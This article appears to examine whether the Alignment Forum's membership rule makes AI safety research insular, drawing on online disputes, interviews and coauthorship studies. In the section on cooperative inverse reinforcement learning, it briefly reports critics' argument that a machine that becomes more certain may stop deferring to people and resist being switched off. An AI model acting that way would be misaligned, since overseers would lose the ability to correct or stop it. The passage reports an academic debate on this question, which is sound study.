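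Habryka thought Hase was comparing the wrong things. He said researchers usually have nowhere to comment on a published journal article, while someone who comments on LessWrong will probably get a reply. He thought membership was more like serving on a conference committee or editing a journal, roles he found at least as opaque. He also said conferences look accessible to people who already attend them, but much less so to someone outside academia, like himself.

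Each man described the venue he knew how to use. A doctoral student with a finished paper may well find a conference easier. Someone with no university post and a three-paragraph objection has almost no chance of publishing it in a journal, but can post it on LessWrong the same day if they have an established account.

One commenter suggested that people stop calling the forum "closed" and ask separately whether the public could read it and whether the public could write on it. The commenter thought the forum had made alignment discussion much easier for the public to read than academic discussion. After following the argument, they were surprised to find that they also thought it was easier to write on. They had never thought of a LessWrong post as a submission to the Alignment Forum, because they hadn't realized anyone was deciding whether to promote it. They expected academics to keep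 believing that journals were more open.

The site's design encouraged that belief. In 2021 it showed a comment box to visitors who weren't logged in. When they submitted a comment, the site prompted them to log in, and if they weren't members, the box then disappeared along with their text. The team called this a bug and promised to fix it. Steven Byrnes, who posts on the forum, planned to end some of his posts with an email address and a link to the LessWrong copy so that readers could reach him. One member was also confused, having never noticed the explanatory post on the front page.

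The review queue has since addressed much of Hase's complaint, but LessWrong's screening of new accounts remains an obstacle. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of AI risk discussion, describes this screening as "a form of gatekeeping that deters low-effort content". Journals and conferences also screen submissions, though, and usually take months to do so.

### What puts academics off

Hase worried more about what other AI researchers would think of how the forum worked. In 2021 he wrote that most of them still saw the safety community's beliefs as fringe, and that candidates for professorships left the subject out of their job talks because they expected to lose the offer if they mentioned it. He imagined telling a colleague about a great AI safety forum where you could take part only by posting on a rationality forum and hoping somebody noticed, and then having to explain what rationality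 was. He also warned that a membership based so heavily on trust could look like an "old boys' club".

He was predicting these reactions and named no one who had turned away for this reason. Academia's view of AI safety has also changed. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Celia Ford for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in December 2025 that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in academia. She compared academics' earlier suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

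The visible ranks on LessWrong could be insulting too, as the complaint during the 2018 beta shows. But the person who complained had no interest in contributing to technical AI discussion and wanted a way to hide the Alignment Forum's posts, so the rule had not shut out a researcher in this case.

Rohin Shah's reasons for holding back from posting are more telling, because he was an insider. In a 2019 thread about what discouraged safety researchers from posting, he said that the audience on both sites mostly held assumptions he didn't share. He first called these "the MIRI viewpoint", then "viewpoint X" because the first name wasn't quite right. People with this outlook focused on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which assign a score to every possible outcome. They wanted each idea to connect by logical steps to a full solution, and they cared more about precision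 than about whether a method could tolerate errors.

Shah judged that roughly the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, all came from viewpoint X. In his own series on how AI systems might learn human values, the chapter with the view he wanted to get across received fewer upvotes than most of the material he had written to prepare readers for it. He expected that critical comments from people with viewpoint X would often be no use to him, but that he would still feel obliged to answer them. He had good discussions elsewhere with people closer to his own view, many of them at CHAI.

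The membership rule didn't keep Shah out, but it may have helped produce the audience he described. Moderators who invite people whose comments they would promote will tend to pick people who care about the same questions they do. The forum also drew on LessWrong and MIRI for its early users, and an open forum with those origins might have attracted a similar audience. Shah's count of posts isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

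### The dispute over Hadfield-Menell's research

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an academic who works on AI safety, complained more harshly over several days on Twitter that LessWrong's alignment community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. An economist he knew had posted a theoretical paper on LessWrong that suggested alignment might be easier than Eliezer Yudkowsky thought. According to Hadfield-Menell, commenters attacked the paper's assumptions and never engaged with what followed from them, and the economist gave up on the subject.

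Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody could check the story. Habryka guessed that it was largely misleading. He said LessWrong was much better than most academic fields at distinguishing "if X then Y" from a claim that X is true.

They then discussed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical model in which a machine learns a person's goal by working with them. Hadfield-Menell had published it in 2016 with Stuart Russell and others, and meant it as a way to state alignment problems precisely and compare possible solutions. He said that people from LessWrong kept treating it as a proposed solution, showing that it failed, and telling others not to work on it.

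Habryka blamed Russell for this reading. Russell was the better-known coauthor, had written a popular book, and in Habryka's view had promoted the model as if it solved large parts of the problem. Russell argued that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Critics replied that the machine will become more certain as it learns, and may then stop deferring to people while still wrong about what they want. Habryka thought Russell had never dealt with this objection.

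He also denied that the community had dismissed the work. LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and he had spent over 50 hours on the subject. He wished the site had given it less attention. Hadfield-Menell answered that critics should judge his idea by the paper he wrote, and that he was not reassured by a large number of posts attacking a misreading.

Habryka's best point was that Hadfield-Menell had apparently never posted on LessWrong to correct the misreading, and Hadfield-Menell agreed. He had explained the idea to many LessWrong users at conferences and workshops, and had seen how exhausting the site could be for people who didn't share its users' beliefs. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with the site had experiences like his. Habryka believed that users would have answered such a post in depth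 and quickly changed their minds.

Lawrence Chan, who had been at CHAI, thought both sides were partly right. He agreed that Russell had spoken about the idea more and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't tried to explain it on LessWrong. But he said the site's users hadn't engaged with it very well or charitably, and he suspected that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. He also remembered academic reviewers making the same mistake when papers used the model as a framework, rejecting them for not containing a new algorithm. He estimated that about 25 hours of work on a clear example might have improved the discussion a good deal, and he regretted not doing it himself.

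Chan's account makes it harder to blame LessWrong alone, since academic peer review produced the same misunderstanding. The membership rule had even less to do with the misunderstanding. Hadfield-Menell didn't say that anyone had refused him membership, and LessWrong would have let him reply. His case shows a drawback of tying the two sites together, since an academic who wants to avoid LessWrong can't post on the Alignment Forum without the post also appearing on LessWrong.

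### Why safety researchers skip academic venues

Some researchers also have little wish to address anyone outside the field. In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described several conversations in which he had urged safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

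Krueger answered that people whom non-publishing researchers had never met might have useful expertise, and that these researchers could learn to write papers or hire someone to help. He blamed incentives and concluded that funders should make their money conditional on work that outsiders could follow. He also suspected, in what he called a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come to them and more skilled competitors are less likely to show that their work is wrong or obsolete. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of doing this on purpose.

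One full-time alignment researcher replied that aiming for conferences could halve some people's research output, or do more harm if it changed what they chose to work on. He argued that alignment researchers, like climate modellers, should spend most of their time talking to each other in their own jargon. Academics who care about AI risk already carry ideas between academia and alignment research. He had no peer-reviewed neuroscience papers, but he was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time publishing.

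Another commenter, who writes for both journals and forums, thought he was unusually proactive and that most people would find it easier to reach other fields by publishing. Researchers can also easily believe they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly point out that someone has already done the work. And because the author puts in the effort to publish while others get most of the benefit, researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little.

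There is some evidence that AI safety researchers duplicate existing work. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. The argument that the Alignment Forum keeps outsiders out is weaker, since anyone can read it for free, while many journals charge for access. But an outsider who finds a mistake in a forum post needs a member or an administrator to help the criticism reach the same readers.

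Publishing more papers wouldn't guarantee outside scrutiny. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its central claim. He coded this small pilot sample alone, so it gives only a rough idea of how rare such checks are.

### Does the field talk mainly to itself?

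Ford cites the membership rule as one example of how the field is "especially walled off, intentionally so". Most of her evidence is instead that researchers live and work in a few cities, often share friends and partners, and depend on a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism. She argues that such a group can mistake shared opinions for truth. She also credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely match.

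Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest of these donors. This gives the outlet a reason to avoid criticizing the field, which perhaps makes its criticism more credible. But Ford doesn't compare members with non-members or the forum with an open one, so her article can't show how much the membership rule contributes to insularity.

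People inside the field have made the same criticism. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 experts using a standard set of questions. Ford reports in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) that the mistakes these experts complained about most were overly theoretical argument and insularity. Her article is mainly about the field's neglect of the public and politics, which admitting more researchers to a technical forum would do little to fix.

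In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads its ideas. They argued that its web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another and hold the community together. They were also concerned about the community's growing influence, because its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations.

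The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. In this story, the forums make it easy to enter the community, and the danger is that newcomers absorb its assumptions. A rule that keeps most newcomers from posting directly on one forum might make them more deferential, but it is very unlikely to be the main reason they absorb those assumptions.

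The same issue of *First Monday* gives a reason to doubt that academic venues would provide neutral scrutiny. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications.

### Who writes papers with whom

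Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one kind of separation, between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. They collected about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to its keywords, and labelled authors by adding up their papers. Then they linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

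They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The share was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall share can be higher than both because a collaboration between the two groups lowers each group's share but is counted only once in the total. The three figures are exactly consistent if the calculation excludes collaborations that involve a mixed author.

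Leaving out mixed authors would be a large omission, because they make up 51% of the network. The 83.1% would then cover only collaborations among specialists in the two subjects. That is still high, since about half of those collaborations would stay within one group if specialists chose coauthors without regard to subject. But it wouldn't mean that four-fifths of all collaborations in the network stay within one group.

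Some of the other differences are smaller. Within five coauthorship steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffle the labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but this share is 52.9% even with shuffled labels, so the reliance on a few go-betweens mostly reflects the structure of the whole network.

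The study can't show whether the Alignment Forum's membership rule made any of this worse, because it covers conference papers but not preprints or forum posts, and it doesn't identify forum members. A test of the rule's effect would need to compare members with similar researchers who never joined, ideally before and after 2018. Coauthorship data also don't show what researchers read. Roytburg and Miller themselves cite an Alignment Forum post when they introduce the terms outer and inner alignment.

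Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that safety and ethics researchers largely shared the same goals but lacked access to each other's knowledge and contacts. One had trouble connecting experts in human-centred AI with people who wanted to learn about it. Interviewees valued a conference meant to bring the two fields together, but felt that it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". If they are right, opening up one forum's membership would not help unless ethics researchers also had a reason to go there.

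### Was the discussion more open before?

Habryka also defended the forum more broadly, arguing that it had made the field's discussion more public, whereas most fields hold theirs in private meetings and conversations that outsiders can't follow. He asked Hase which other fields had a similar forum without very high standards for membership, and which forums with membership let everyone read the discussion. Hase agreed that the forum had brought AI safety further into public view, but objected that letting people watch a community's discussions didn't make it easier to join them.

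Shah's experience shows why researchers might prefer to talk privately. He and another researcher had been arguing in the comments about impact measures, which try to limit how much an AI system changes the world. They switched to private messages and, by his estimate, came to understand each other about five times as fast. They no longer had to justify every statement for an audience. Shah doubted that even he would understand the messages two months later, so he posted a summary for everyone else.

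A public forum therefore has to offer researchers enough to justify the extra work of writing there. If the founders were right that many researchers would refuse to use a forum with open membership, outsiders might have had less to read without the restriction. It is hard to say how much less, because LessWrong already hosted public discussion of alignment before 2018. Even the person questioning Shah in the 2019 thread liked the idea of a separate online space for researchers who shared Shah's views, as long as everyone else could follow the discussion.
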